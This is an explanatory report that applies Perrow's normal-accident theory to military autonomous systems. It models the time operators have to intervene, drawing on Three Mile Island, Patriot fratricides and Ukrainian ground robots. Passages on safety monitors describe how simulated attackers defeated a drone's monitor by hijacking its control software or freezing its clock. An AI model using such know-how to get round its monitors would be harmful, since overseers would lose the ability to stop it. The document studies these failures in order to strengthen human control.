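# Complexity and Coupling in Undersea, Space, Cyber and Land Autonomous Systems

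## What complexity and coupling mean, and the systems compared

Military autonomy is the use of machines that, once activated, carry out a task without a person directing each step. Armed forces use such machines underwater, in orbit, on computer networks and on land. These settings differ greatly in how fast a mistake does harm and how long an order takes to reach the machine, so a fault that an operator could safely ignore in one setting may be too late to stop in another.

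These systems can be compared along two dimensions taken from the study of industrial accidents. The Yale sociologist Charles Perrow used them in *Normal Accidents* (1984) to sort technologies from post offices to nuclear power stations. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in ways that are unplanned, unfamiliar or hidden from operators. Tight coupling means that a failure passes quickly from part to part, with little slack to stop it or make up for the loss. Slack is spare time, distance, resources or alternatives.

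Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, several failures will sooner or later interact in a way nobody anticipated, and the damage will spread before anyone can work out what is happening. He called this a normal accident, or system accident. By "normal" he meant that the accident follows from how the system is built, though he thought such accidents were rare. He compares them to dying, which is normal for people although each person does it only once, in a passage that appears in a reader's notes on the 1999 edition, *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022).

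### The signs of each

Complexity in this sense has little to do with sophistication. Building fighter aircraft is difficult, but Perrow classed it as linear because the steps follow an order that everyone expects and can see. Most interactions in any system are linear. Piccard's *Book Review* (2011), written for a university course on energy and entropy, gives rough figures of 90% linear for systems prone to these accidents and 99% for safer ones.

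Perrow's own encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal* (2001), lists eight signs of a complex system, which in plain words are these:

- Unrelated parts sit close together.
- Several parts depend on one shared component, so one cause can disable them all (a common-mode failure).
- Subsystems connect to one another, which makes a faulty one hard to isolate.
- Operators have few substitutes for a part, a material or a specialist.
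- Feedback loops carry the effects of a change back to where it began.
- Controls serve several purposes and affect one another.
- Operators infer the state of the system from indirect readings.
- Nobody fully understands some of the processes.

The signs of tight coupling are that a process cannot wait, its steps run in only one order, only one method reaches the goal, and there are few spare supplies, equipment or staff. Perrow's book defines it briefly as "no slack or buffer or give between two items", as quoted in HiddenCove's *When Accidents Are Normal*.

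His last sign of tight coupling is that the only backups are those the designers thought of beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, people can also improvise a backup on the spot. A machine with nobody aboard is at a disadvantage because improvising normally requires someone there to work on it by hand.

### Four corners, and where ships and spacecraft went

Perrow's chart places systems on two axes, one from linear to complex and the other from loose to tight. A post office is linear and loose, because when a sorting machine jams, everyone can see the problem and the letters can wait. A university is complex but loose. Its departments affect one another in unplanned ways, but another teacher can stand in for an absent one and a dean can withdraw a bad decision. A dam is linear and tight, because engineers may understand why it is failing but be unable to hold back the water. A nuclear power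 plant is complex and tight, which is the dangerous quadrant. Both properties are matters of degree, and Perrow warned against treating the quadrants as boxes.

Two of Perrow's placements bear directly on military autonomy. *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* puts space missions in the dangerous quadrant, alongside chemical plants and military early warning, and classes marine transport as linear and tightly coupled, like dams and railways.

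These should not be applied unchanged to satellites and robot submarines. Perrow's discussion of spaceflight dealt largely with crewed missions. He traced much of their complexity to the equipment needed to keep astronauts alive and bring them home, which an uncrewed satellite does not need.

The placement of ships is even less certain, because Perrow's own work conflicts with it. His 2001 article opens with a list of complex and tightly coupled systems that includes marine transport. Some of the accidents in his book also look far from linear. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* grazed a wreck in the Mississippi that some charts had in the wrong place. The gash was where a cargo tank met the pump room, and oil seeped through the pump room into the hot engine room, turned to vapour and exploded. The crew had no way of knowing that a slight jolt had opened a path from the cargo to the engine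 room.

In another case, the captain of the *Torrey Canyon*, hurrying to catch a tide, took a short cut through the Scilly Islands at full speed and ran aground. Perrow said the pressure to arrive on time had used up slack and pushed the voyage towards the dangerous quadrant of the chart. The same ship's position can therefore change with time pressure, which is a concern for anyone placing military systems on the chart.

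### Three Mile Island

The theory came out of an accident at a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) retells the accident for defence planners as a warning about autonomous weapons, and the useful part of the account is its timings of the accident.

The accident began when a seal leaked and moisture reached an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps needed to cool the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically, but a valve that maintenance staff had left shut blocked their flow, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it was closed. As the core heated up, control rods dropped in and stopped the chain reaction. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open, so cooling water kept escaping. After 13 seconds, the automatic safety systems had acted and the operators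 had responded quickly, but neither had fixed the cause.

The operators found the shut valve after eight minutes. They needed two hours and 20 minutes to find the valve that was stuck open, and by then a third of the cooling water had gone. The control room had about 2,000 alarms.

Accounts differ on why the stuck valve stayed hidden for so long. Scharre writes that its indicator light failed, while Piccard explains that the light showed only that the valve had received the order to close. Piccard's version is probably right, since Perrow describes it the same way elsewhere in the book. It is also more troubling, because it means the light worked as its designers intended.

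Meanwhile the operators made matters worse by cutting back the emergency water. Their training had taught them to fear overfilling a tank that absorbs pressure shocks. Over half of the core melted, and Perrow credits saving the rest to the insight of someone who arrived about two hours in and looked at the problem afresh. Nobody died, and the cleanup cost about $1 billion.

The confusion came from complexity. A seal and a set of pumps were unexpectedly connected, a paper tag disabled an instrument, and a light indicated that a command had been carried out when it had only been sent. Coupling made this confusion dangerous because a reactor core keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and only a steady flow of water can carry that heat away. The plant therefore had no safe state, which is a condition that a system can enter by itself and in which it does no further harm while waiting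 for instructions. If the core could have been left alone safely for three hours, the plant would have lost only a morning's electricity production.

The two properties also interact, because complexity lengthens the time people need and coupling shortens the time they have. The operators took roughly 650 times as long to find the second valve as the opening sequence took to unfold. The later comparison is an attempt to measure the intervention window, which is the gap between the time needed and the time available.

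The plant had some unplanned slack. Staff kept coolant moving with two pumps not designed for the job, and although one soon failed, the other ran for days. But this improvisation relied on people being in the plant.

Perrow distinguished system accidents from component failure accidents, which are far more common and in which one or more parts fail in a sequence that people could have foreseen. Scharre includes the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in his discussion of normal accidents. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* excludes it, along with Chernobyl and the gas leak at Bhopal, because people made large and avoidable mistakes in each case. Perrow's stricter usage seems better, since otherwise any sufficiently bad accident would count as evidence for the theory.

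### What autonomy does to accident risk

Scharre divides human control into three types. In semi-autonomous operation, the machine performs a task, then stops until a person approves the next one. In supervised operation, it continues unless a person intervenes. In fully autonomous operation, nobody can watch and intervene in time. The damage a failing system can do depends on how hazardous its task and surroundings are and how long it runs before someone corrects it.

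On this account, human approval is valuable mostly because it interrupts the weapon's operation. A semi-autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target has to wait for a person to approve the attack. A fully autonomous one could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and if the flaw were in its software, every other weapon of the same type could do the same.

Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, though. On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The electronic system that should have identified the jet as friendly did not work. A person still had to approve the shot and did so, and the crew died. Army researchers blamed automation bias, which is uncritical trust in a machine's output.

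Commanders responded by keeping Patriots on standby. Nine days later a battery falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. Its operator brought the system to ready, but it was in automatic-fire mode and shot down a US Navy fighter, killing the pilot. This second accident is much closer to what Perrow had in mind, because interference, a forgotten or unnoticed setting and a sensible reaction to a false alarm combined to defeat a precaution taken after the first accident.

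Automation tightens coupling by removing the delay, a form of slack, that a person introduces between two steps of a process. While reading the output of the first step, the person may notice that it makes no sense, call somebody, or pause. If software passes the output straight to the next step, an error can reach the end of the process before anyone has looked at it.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe several pressures toward tight coupling. They worry about the need to fight at machine speed, which makes pausing for a human decision a disadvantage. Automated systems may also narrow leaders' options in a crisis, and having fewer alternatives is one of Perrow's signs of tight coupling. The rule-based automation they mostly have in mind is also brittle, because it keeps following its rules in situations they don't cover, where a person might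 improvise.

Automation can also loosen coupling. Horowitz and colleagues expect well-designed automation to process information faster and so give decision-makers more time. Coupling loosens if the commander gets the extra time to decide, but tightens if the time saved is used to act sooner than the enemy.

Automation can also raise complexity. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a review of accident theories from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, points out that an automatic controller is one more thing to understand, and that operators who no longer run a process by hand are out of practice when the controller fails.

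The review also explains why Perrow thought some systems could not be managed well. Tight coupling requires central control, so that everyone reacts quickly and in step, but complexity requires leaving decisions to the people closest to the trouble, because only they can make sense of it. No organisation can fully do both. *Normal Accidents* has critics, and *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* calls the theory "unnecessarily pessimistic", but uncrewed machines make this dilemma worse. Nobody is close to the trouble, so decisions left to whoever is on the spot are left to the software.

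### The four kinds of system

Many uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs) are shaped like torpedoes, and some are as large as small submarines. Navies use them to hunt for mines, survey the seabed and gather intelligence, and are developing larger ones to carry weapons or other payloads. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so for much of a mission the person in charge cannot watch or direct the vehicle. She approves the route and the rules before launch, and learns what happened when the vehicle surfaces, sends a brief message by sound or comes home.

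Military satellites relay communications, take pictures, watch for missile launches and broadcast navigation signals. Onboard software keeps each satellite powered and pointed the right way, and in some fleets it also determines when to manoeuvre to avoid another object. Controllers on the ground monitor the spacecraft, often many at once, and plan or review their manoeuvres, but they cannot stop a satellite in its orbit while they decide what to do.

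Autonomous cyber systems are programs, increasingly AI agents, that work inside computer networks. Attackers use them to find weaknesses, break in and move from machine to machine, and defenders use them to spot intruders and cut off infected computers. They have no vehicle to track and often run on somebody else's equipment. A human supervisor sets targets and permissions, then watches alerts and logs, because the actions happen too fast for a person to approve each one.

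Uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs) run on wheels or tracks. They carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, and lay or clear mines, and some are armed with a gun. An operator usually watches a camera feed and drives the vehicle by radio or cable, while software handles some tasks, such as following a route. One person controlling one machine is the most familiar arrangement of the four. If remote control fails, someone may be able to walk over and switch the vehicle off.

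For each of these, the comparison has to establish whether anyone finds out when something goes wrong, whether they can understand what happened, and whether an order can arrive and take effect before the harm is done. The answers should show which domains come closest to the dangerous quadrant, and whether a domain as broad as "undersea" or "space" can have a single place on Perrow's chart.

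## How to measure the time left for people to intervene

Whether an order can take effect before harm occurs depends on three quantities that can vary independently, though people tend to confuse them when they call a system fast or slow. Latency is the delay before information or a command arrives, including any wait for the next contact. Tempo is the rate at which events needing a decision arrive. Time-to-effect is the time from a fault or wrong action to the harm it causes.

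Latency reduces the time left to intervene. Someone steering a robot towards a ditch by cable can stop it almost at once, but if a relay delays the commands by two seconds, the same robot at the same speed may fall in. *LAVQA* (2025), a study of remote help for self-driving cars, models an operator who sees the scene at time t and whose choice takes effect at t + τ, where τ is the latency. The choice counts as safe only if the chance of no collision at t + τ exceeds 1 − λ, where λ is the risk the designers will accept. The operator therefore has to predict what the scene will be like at t + τ, and she usually does this by eye.

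The tempo of a rocket attack on a base can increase even when the rockets' flight time stays the same. A crew that can check one incoming rocket may be unable to check a salvo of twenty in the same time. Scharre cites such saturation attacks as a case where armed forces already use human-supervised weapons that fire without waiting for approval.

His example of an autonomous car with a steering wheel focuses on time-to-effect. An attentive person can stop the car at low speed, but at highway speed in dense traffic, the wheel gives an inattentive person "merely the illusion of control".

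### The intervention window

The intervention window, W, puts these delays into one sum:

W = T(effect) − [t(detect) + t(link) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act)]

- T(effect) is the time-to-effect.
- t(detect) runs from the fault until an instrument or a person registers a sign of it.
- t(link) is all the time that reports and orders spend in transit, in both directions, plus any wait until the machine is next in contact.
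- t(understand) is the time people need to work out correctly what is wrong.
- t(decide) is the time they need to choose a response, including any wait for permission.
- t(act) is the time to enter the order and for the machine to carry it out.

If W is positive, people can prevent the harm and W is their margin. If it is negative, their order takes effect too late.

This formula is a synthesis, and no standard contains it in this form. It starts from Scharre's concern with how long a failing system runs before someone corrects it. The closest calculation is in a guide to estimating human error from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. Analysts using the guide take the time from the start of an event until an action would no longer help, and subtract the delay before operators receive and acknowledge a warning. The result is the time available, which they compare with the time required to detect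 and understand the problem, decide what to do and carry out the action.

The NRC includes walking to the equipment and putting on protective clothing in the time required. Operators control a remote machine, such as a satellite, over a communications link, so the calculation needs a separate term for the link. The NRC also counts the time until the plant reaches the necessary condition, not just until somebody opens a valve. Similarly, t(act) for a vehicle has to include its braking time.

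Two established engineering measures resemble W but correspond to T(effect) alone. One is process safety time, from IEC 61511, a standard for chemical plants, refineries and similar works. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) defines it as the time between a failure in the process or its basic control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. It depends only on the process, so faster safety equipment does not change it. The equipment has to detect the failure and finish its work within that time, allowing for lags such as the cooling of a vessel.

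The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 uses the fault-tolerant time interval, which *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) defines as the minimum time from a fault in the vehicle's electronics to a possible hazardous event. A safety manual from the chip maker Texas Instruments treats the two measures as similar.

ISO 26262 also contains something close to the rest of the formula. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that the time to detect a fault plus the time to bring the vehicle to a safe state must be less than the fault-tolerant time interval. W is the time left over when a person does part of that work. The same paper describes a trade-off Perrow would have recognised. Spreading a function over many components adds delay, while centralising it in one computer removes delay but creates a single point of failure.

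The main difference is the person, and engineers do not agree on whether a human response belongs in the safety function that process safety time is meant to constrain. On Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, the engineer Ed Marszal takes the strict side in a long committee dispute about alarms that prompt an operator to push a button. He says the standard's rules for safety instrumented systems do not apply without an automatic loop. That may be sensible for a refinery, but for a remotely supervised weapon it would exclude the human response, which is the one that matters.

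T(effect) is also less exact than a formula makes it look. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* reports that engineers can record precisely when a fault occurs, but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. A missile raises the same difficulty, because the crew's deadline is shortly before impact if they can abort the missile in flight, but at launch if they cannot.

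### A worked case

In a hypothetical example, a steering fault leaves an uncrewed patrol boat heading for a reef 600 metres away at one metre per second, so harm occurs after 600 seconds. Monitoring software takes 60 seconds to flag the fault. Sending the report and the order takes 300 seconds in total, most of it waiting for a relay satellite. The operator takes 120 seconds to understand the problem and 60 to decide, and the boat takes 30 to stop. These delays total 570 seconds, so W is 30 seconds.

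If the link delay doubles to 600 seconds, the total rises to 870 seconds and W falls to −270, so the boat hits the reef four and a half minutes before the order could have stopped it. The link delay alone now takes up the entire time-to-effect, and even an operator who understood and decided instantly would be too late. Better training therefore cannot prevent the collision, but a shorter link delay or a slower boat could. At half the speed, harm follows after 1,200 seconds, and W is 330 seconds even with the 600-second link delay.

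The time left for a person to intervene can end abruptly. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) simulated two drones and a ground vehicle guarding a stretch of coast against an intruding drone. The defenders could launch an interception only after a human supervisor authorised it. The interception went ahead in all 20 runs at each authorisation delay of 0, 5 and 10 seconds, but never with a delay of 20 seconds. The camera could see the intruder for about 8.5 seconds and each confirmation stayed valid for 10, so the evidence expired after about 18.5 seconds. This deadline was for approving an action, but a deadline for stopping one is calculated the same way.

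Part of that deadline came from a setting, the 10 seconds for which the designers had chosen to keep a confirmation valid. Borghoff and colleagues conclude that designers should set this figure with the expected human decision time in mind, and accept that a longer validity brings more risk of acting on stale evidence. Intervention windows that are short because of a configuration setting are much easier to fix than those that are short because of physics.

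Handing a decision to software shortens t(decide) if the software follows a simple rule, but a large AI model may be slower than a person. *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026) tested AI-controlled robots on handling tasks with a time limit. An agent running GPT-6.1 Sol on a high reasoning setting scored 0% in real time, 23.3% when the experimenters sped up its computation tenfold, and 46.1% when they sped it up a hundredfold. Human operators scored 85.4% in real time, and 67.2% on tasks where the event came suddenly. Some of the robots' failed attempts began well but ran out of time. Models are getting faster, so the gap may not last, but t(decide) needs to be measured for machines as well as people.

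### When alerts arrive faster than people can deal with them

So far the operator has had only one problem to deal with. When there are several, tempo also matters. If r events arrive per second and each takes a person s seconds, handling them requires r × s people. With fewer on duty, a queue forms and keeps growing.

Suppose the operators oversee a fleet of patrol boats and one alert arrives every minute. Each alert takes one person 180 seconds to understand and decide on, so keeping up requires three people (180 seconds divided by 60). If only two are on duty, they clear two alerts every three minutes while three arrive. After ten minutes, a new alert waits about five minutes before anyone looks at it.

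That wait reduces the time left to intervene. The boat in the worked case had a margin of 30 seconds, and the wait reaches 30 seconds within the first minute. After that, every similar fault puts a boat on the reef, even though the alerts are no harder and the operators work at the same speed. Three operators would not really be enough either, because alerts come in bursts and the third operator has no spare time to catch up.

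The queue also limits how many machines one person can supervise. A ratio of machines to people that works on a quiet day can fail when a storm, a software fault or an enemy disrupts many machines at once, because r then jumps while the number of people stays the same.

### Why the shortest windows matter more than the average

Suppose one system gives its operators ten minutes to spare on each of 100 faults, and another gives them 20 minutes to spare on 99 faults but is five minutes too short on the last. The second system has almost twice the average spare time, but it has the accident, because spare time on one fault cannot make up for a shortage on another.

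Safety engineers define the time available for a response conservatively. The fault-tolerant time interval is a minimum, and EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, adds in *Process Safety Time* that a safety system should respond quickly enough under worst-case conditions.

The NRC goes further and treats both sides of the comparison as probability distributions. The chance of being late is the chance that the time required exceeds the time available:

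P(late) = P(T required > T available)

Most crews finish a task in similar times, but a few take far longer. The NRC therefore recommends modeling the time required with a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. The chance of failure can depend heavily on that tail. The NRC also warns that analysts who use one fixed figure for the time available will underestimate the chance of finishing too late.

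If 570 seconds is the patrol boat operators' median response time instead of a fixed one, and about one response in six takes at least 35% longer than that, they will miss the 600-second deadline about 43% of the time, assuming response times follow a lognormal curve. A fixed response time would have left them 30 seconds to spare. To bring the chance of being late down to 1%, they would need about 19 minutes before the reef.

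People can finish a task in time and still get it wrong, and the NRC counts these mistakes separately. If P(error) is the chance that people get the task wrong even with enough time, the overall chance of failure is 1 − (1 − P(error)) × (1 − P(late)). Time pressure raises P(error), so as the time left shrinks, people make more mistakes even when they finish in time. Hermanns and Teubner, whose work Borghoff and colleagues cite, found that people under time pressure were worse at telling correct AI answers from faulty ones, particularly when the task was complex.

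Averages can mislead about T(effect) too. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) estimates how long a delegated AI system can run without a person by dividing its buffer, the distance between its current performance and the lowest acceptable level, by the rate at which performance drifts down. The reef case uses the same calculation, dividing 600 metres of clear water by a speed of one metre per second. This works when the drift is steady. When random fluctuation dominates, the average time to reach the limit becomes infinite in the idealised model, because a few runs move far from the limit and take extremely long to return. Many other runs reach the limit early, so an operator who planned around the average would wrongly conclude that nobody needed to be on duty.

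The average is even less useful in war, because an enemy who knows when the link is poor or the operators are busy can attack then. Faults in a refinery aren't deliberately timed for when operators are least able to respond.

### How hidden interactions use up the time

Complexity mainly lengthens t(understand). When parts affect one another in unexpected ways, the readings do not fit any familiar fault, and people spend time on wrong explanations. According to Scharre, after the oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, the astronauts and ground controllers needed 17 minutes to trace the instrument readings to their source. The astronauts could also draw on the bang they had heard and the jolt they had felt, whereas the operator of an uncrewed vehicle has only the readings.

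If the patrol boat's operator needed 17 minutes rather than two, W would fall from 30 seconds to −870 seconds, even with the reef, the speed and the link unchanged. By Perrow's definitions, the boat would have become more complex but not more tightly coupled, yet the operator would no longer have time to intervene.

The period t(understand) has to run until people understand enough to choose the right action, which may be well after they identify the initial fault. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disengaged. Eleven seconds later, the pilots had correctly identified that they had lost their airspeed readings, and the aircraft was still flying normally. They then misread how it was behaving and made a series of errors that stalled it. They understood the situation too late, and all 228 people aboard died.

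Engineers can time how long crews take to understand faults that they have thought of, but a normal accident comes from an interaction that nobody thought of, so its t(understand) can't be calculated in advance. At Three Mile Island, a stuck valve stayed hidden for more than two hours, a figure that would have looked absurd in a planning document. A window calculated for known faults is therefore best treated as an upper limit, and the more complex the system, the further below that limit the real window may be.

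*Accountable partial understanding* (2026), which deals with oversight of AI agents, lists authority, evidence and an interface, as well as time, as conditions for meaningful intervention. Someone who can only approve or reject a recommendation she cannot examine does not meet these conditions, however much time she has.

### Whether the machine can wait safely

Two systems with the same negative W can differ greatly in danger because the window does not account for whether the machine has a safe state in which to wait for orders. ISO 26262 requires only that such a state be free of unreasonable risk, not that it be harmless, according to *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017). If the patrol boat stopped its engine and dropped anchor whenever it lost contact, a ten-minute link delay would interrupt the patrol for ten minutes, but the boat would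 not be lost.

Some machines cannot reach a safe state by switching off, such as a car that is still moving at speed when its computer shuts down. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) deals with vehicles that must keep operating after a failure, using a fallback system that takes over within the fault-tolerant time interval. According to *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019), vehicles at the higher levels of automated driving must be able to bring themselves to a minimal risk condition.

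A safe state may also exist but be impossible to reach in time. *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization and Transformation* (2015) analyzes a circuit in which even a momentary wrong current through an actuator, the part that produces movement, is dangerous. The safe state is no current, but the time allowed for reaching it is zero seconds. No person or machine can react that fast, so the designers have to stop the fault from reaching the actuator.

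The safe state also needs a trigger. Lost contact is easy for software to detect, but a wrong target is much harder because the software has no sign that anything is wrong. A boat that anchors when it loses radio contact will still run onto a reef if the radio works but its map is wrong.

The mechanism that enforces the safe state must also not depend on the part that has failed. Borghoff and colleagues tested this by simulating an attacker who took over a drone's control software and flew the drone towards a building. A safety monitor sent a command to stop. The drone hit the building in all ten runs when the monitor relied on the compromised software to carry out that command, but in none when a separate gate blocked the unsafe commands.

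An enemy can also exploit a safe state. In another of their tests, the experimenters held the safety monitor's clock at zero. The monitor could no longer check whether its sensor data were fresh, so it blocked every command, and a healthy vehicle stayed grounded in all ten runs. This would be a nuisance for a delivery robot, but a defence system that shuts down whenever someone interferes with it is of little use. Commanders may therefore want machines that keep operating after losing contact, but they will then have to give up some of the protection that a safe state offers.

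### Whether anyone can undo the harm

W also does not measure how serious the harm is. Intervening 270 seconds late could mean four and a half minutes of noise from a false alarm, or it could mean that people die in an attack. For irreversible mistakes, the NRC gives operators no credit for a chance of recovery, even if they notice the mistake promptly. Late orders can still be worth sending. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that delayed action may prevent further harm without reversing what has already spread.

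*Accountable partial understanding* concludes from this that designers can safely automate some actions that are minor, temporary or easy to reverse, while others need review beforehand, limits on duration or explicit human authorisation. It recommends that people sort actions into these groups in advance rather than leave that judgement to the AI agent. This seems right for irreversible actions, since evidence that arrives afterwards is useful only to investigators.

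Scharre defines a machine's damage potential as the harm it can do before someone corrects it. For a weapon, he counts its speed of attack, ammunition and range as well as the time people have to intervene. His comparison of two radar-homing weapons shows why a long mission does not necessarily give people time to intervene.

The HARM, an American anti-radar missile, and the Harpy, a loitering munition, can each destroy one target, and neither returns after launch. The HARM flies for about four and a half minutes. To use it effectively, the crew has to fire it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy can stay in the air for over two and a half hours, searching a wide area for a radar to dive into. Its operators know roughly where radars may be, but they do not choose which one it hits.

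Suppose the HARM and the Harpy have the same flaw and mistake a friendly or civilian radar for an enemy one. The HARM can make this mistake only if the wrong radar is in its narrow field of view during its short flight. The Harpy has more than 30 times as long to come across one and covers much more ground, so its damage potential is greater even if the warheads are identical. Its operators can stop launching more, but they may be unable to recall those already in the air. They also can't count on having the full two and a half hours of flight to intervene, because a mistaken strike could come at any point.

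A machine's endurance adds slack, or time for people to intervene, only if the machine can do no harm until someone responds. Scharre imagines a drone that carries several missiles and stays up for 8 to 24 hours searching for radars. The long flight gives a person time to think if the drone must radio each target and wait for approval, but if it can attack without approval, the extra hours only give it more time to find the wrong radars.

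## Ground robots in Ukraine and the slack that slow movement gives

A supply robot on a dirt track can do far less harm than Scharre's missile-carrying drone. It moves at about the pace of a bicycle, a person usually drives it by video, and it stops on the driver's command. Land robots could be called loosely coupled because they are slow, few and able to stop. The war in Ukraine tests all three claims, and land robots there are no longer few.

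### How many robots there are and what they do

Ukrainian units ran 7,511 supply and evacuation missions with ground robots in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, when one began every 85 seconds on average. The number of missions rose every month and totalled about 171,000 over the ten months. The state news agency Ukrinform (Укрінформ) reported the defence ministry's monthly figures in *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026).

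Units log the missions in Delta, the forces' battlefield-management system, and specialists at Brave1, a government defence-technology programme, verify them. The units earn points they can exchange for equipment, which gives them a reason to record missions they might once have left out. Better record-keeping alone can hardly explain a fourfold rise, because the fleet has also grown. Manufacturers delivered 2,000 robots in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025, according to the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. Ukraine's procurement agency has contracted for over 22,000 more for 2026, according to *Тисячі роботизованих комплексів уже в підрозділах* (2026), an article in the government's newspaper, Урядовий кур’єр.

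Most of these robots carry things. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95% of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2% are combat. In The Insider's *Robots in arms*, an officer at Army Command gives a different split for all missions: 47% supply and evacuation, about 25% engineering, and the rest combat and special tasks. These figures differ too much to show how often armed robots go into action, but in both, most missions are not combat.

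The robots can reach about 15 km/h, but they often go much more slowly. Bidochko writes that a robot near Pokrovsk took 12 hours in March 2026 to fetch a wounded soldier from about 12 kilometres away. If that time covers the trip out and back, the robot averaged about 2 km/h, which is slower than walking.

Ground robot losses are heavy. Supply robots near Pokrovsk survived an average of two sorties, according to The Insider, and one brigade told the manufacturer Tencore in 2025 that it was losing two to five robots a day.

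National totals are much less certain. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) also reports the Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally of only 3,213 since 2022. Part of the difference may be that some robots were hit but not destroyed. *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) counts robots struck in its annual total, but robots destroyed or knocked out in its August figure of over 500. Photographs and videos confirm only 71 Russian and 207 Ukrainian robots knocked out by 1 April 2026.

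Hardly any of these machines drive themselves. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that most need a constant link to an operator and that their autonomy tends to cover single tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions on a screen. The head of Ark Robotics, whom Bidochko cites, estimates that at most 1% of the technological systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Many others sold as autonomous follow a preset path or steer around simple obstacles.

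### What a slow vehicle gains and loses

The best evidence that slow movement creates slack comes from *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), which draws on visits to Ukrainian units in August 2025. Watling watched robots near the front whose drivers sat in the brigade's rear. He found that a two-second video delay does little harm to a robot moving at 12–15 km/h. The same delay would probably make a pilot crash a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft flown by watching the picture from its camera.

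The arithmetic supports his claim. At 15 km/h a robot covers about eight metres in two seconds, while a drone flying at 100 km/h would cover about 55. A robot 50 metres from a crater will reach it in 12 seconds, so a two-second delay leaves the driver ten seconds to notice the crater and brake. An ordinary driver could manage with that intervention window.

Slow movement gives people time to correct a driving mistake, but it also lengthens the period in which the driver has to keep the link and enemy drones may find the robot. Bidochko puts many supply routes at 15 to 20 kilometres. A 20-kilometre route takes 80 minutes at top speed and ten hours at the pace of the Pokrovsk evacuation.

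### How terrain and jamming break the link

The radio signals that carry video travel in nearly straight lines, and a small robot's antenna is close to the ground. A wall, a low rise or dense undergrowth that would not affect an aerial drone can block the signal, and a robot that drives into a ditch may lose contact entirely. Jorge Rivero, who wrote the Modern War Institute article and drove a bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013, recalls that losing line of sight around buildings and ditches was his team's most common cause of mission failure. When it happened, the team leader had to walk up and disarm the bomb by hand.

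Terrain can also make a robot hard to drive when its link is working. Rivero once spent nearly 40 minutes inching a robot down a shallow ravine because none of its four cameras gave him a clear view from above of what the tracks were about to hit. Mud makes this worse, and on one winter evacuation in Ukraine, the wounded soldiers riding on the robot had to clear mud and ice from its camera. If a radio fault cuts the video while a robot is in a crater, the operator can't drive it out until the video returns.

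Russia had already had this problem in Syria with the Uran-9, a heavy tracked robot with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles. According to press reports from 2018, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute told a conference that operators had repeatedly lost control of the robot during trials there. Most interruptions lasted no more than a minute, but two lasted up to an hour and a half. Among buildings, operators could control the robot from only a few hundred metres away, instead of the planned few kilometres.

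A robot that halts with its gun locked for an hour and a half is only out of use for that time, but if its software kept firing, nobody could override it.

The Insider writes that experience from Syria informed later Russian robots such as the Kurier. Eight years after those reports, Russian ground robots were still losing their signal in low-lying terrain.

An enemy can also jam the radio link by transmitting noise on the robot's frequencies, so that the robot cannot pick out its commands or the operator loses the video. Signals from navigation satellites are even easier to drown out because they are very weak when they reach the ground. An operator with clear video can drive without them, but software that relies on them to follow a route or bring the robot home cannot work. Jamming both the radio link and the satellite signals therefore disables the operator's control and the automatic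 backup together, which is a common-mode failure.

Some of the jamming comes from the robot's own side. Watling found that units have to coordinate jamming with their other activities, sometimes down to the platoon level, where vehicles may carry jammers that interfere with their own radios. A jammer switched on to protect a column from drones could cut off the supply robot travelling behind it. Perrow would count this as interactive complexity, though land robots have less of it than a reactor does.

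### What the remedies do to delay and to human control

Ukrainian units switch between several kinds of link, according to distance, terrain and jamming. Each keeps the operator in control under different conditions.

A relay drone hovers within line of sight of both the operator and the robot and passes signals between them. The extra hop adds little delay, and the operator can still stop the robot or refuse to fire. But that control now depends on the drone, which bad weather can ground and the enemy can shoot down.

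A satellite terminal lets the operator sit almost anywhere. Starlink's satellites orbit low enough to add little delay, but the connection may carry only about 10 megabits per second, according to the Modern War Institute, which reduces video quality. Bidochko says the uplink is often too weak for continuous video from a combat robot even when nobody is jamming it. The operator can still refuse a proposed action, but she may need longer to understand it from a poor picture. A satellite outage can also cut off many robots at once. In February 2026, a block on unregistered Starlink terminals in Ukraine forced most of the Russian units using them back to radio.

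Optical fibre is the best link while it is intact. The cable unspools behind the robot and carries good video with almost no delay, and nobody can jam it. But it limits how far the robot can go, and if a blast, shrapnel or rough ground cuts it, the operator instantly loses all control.

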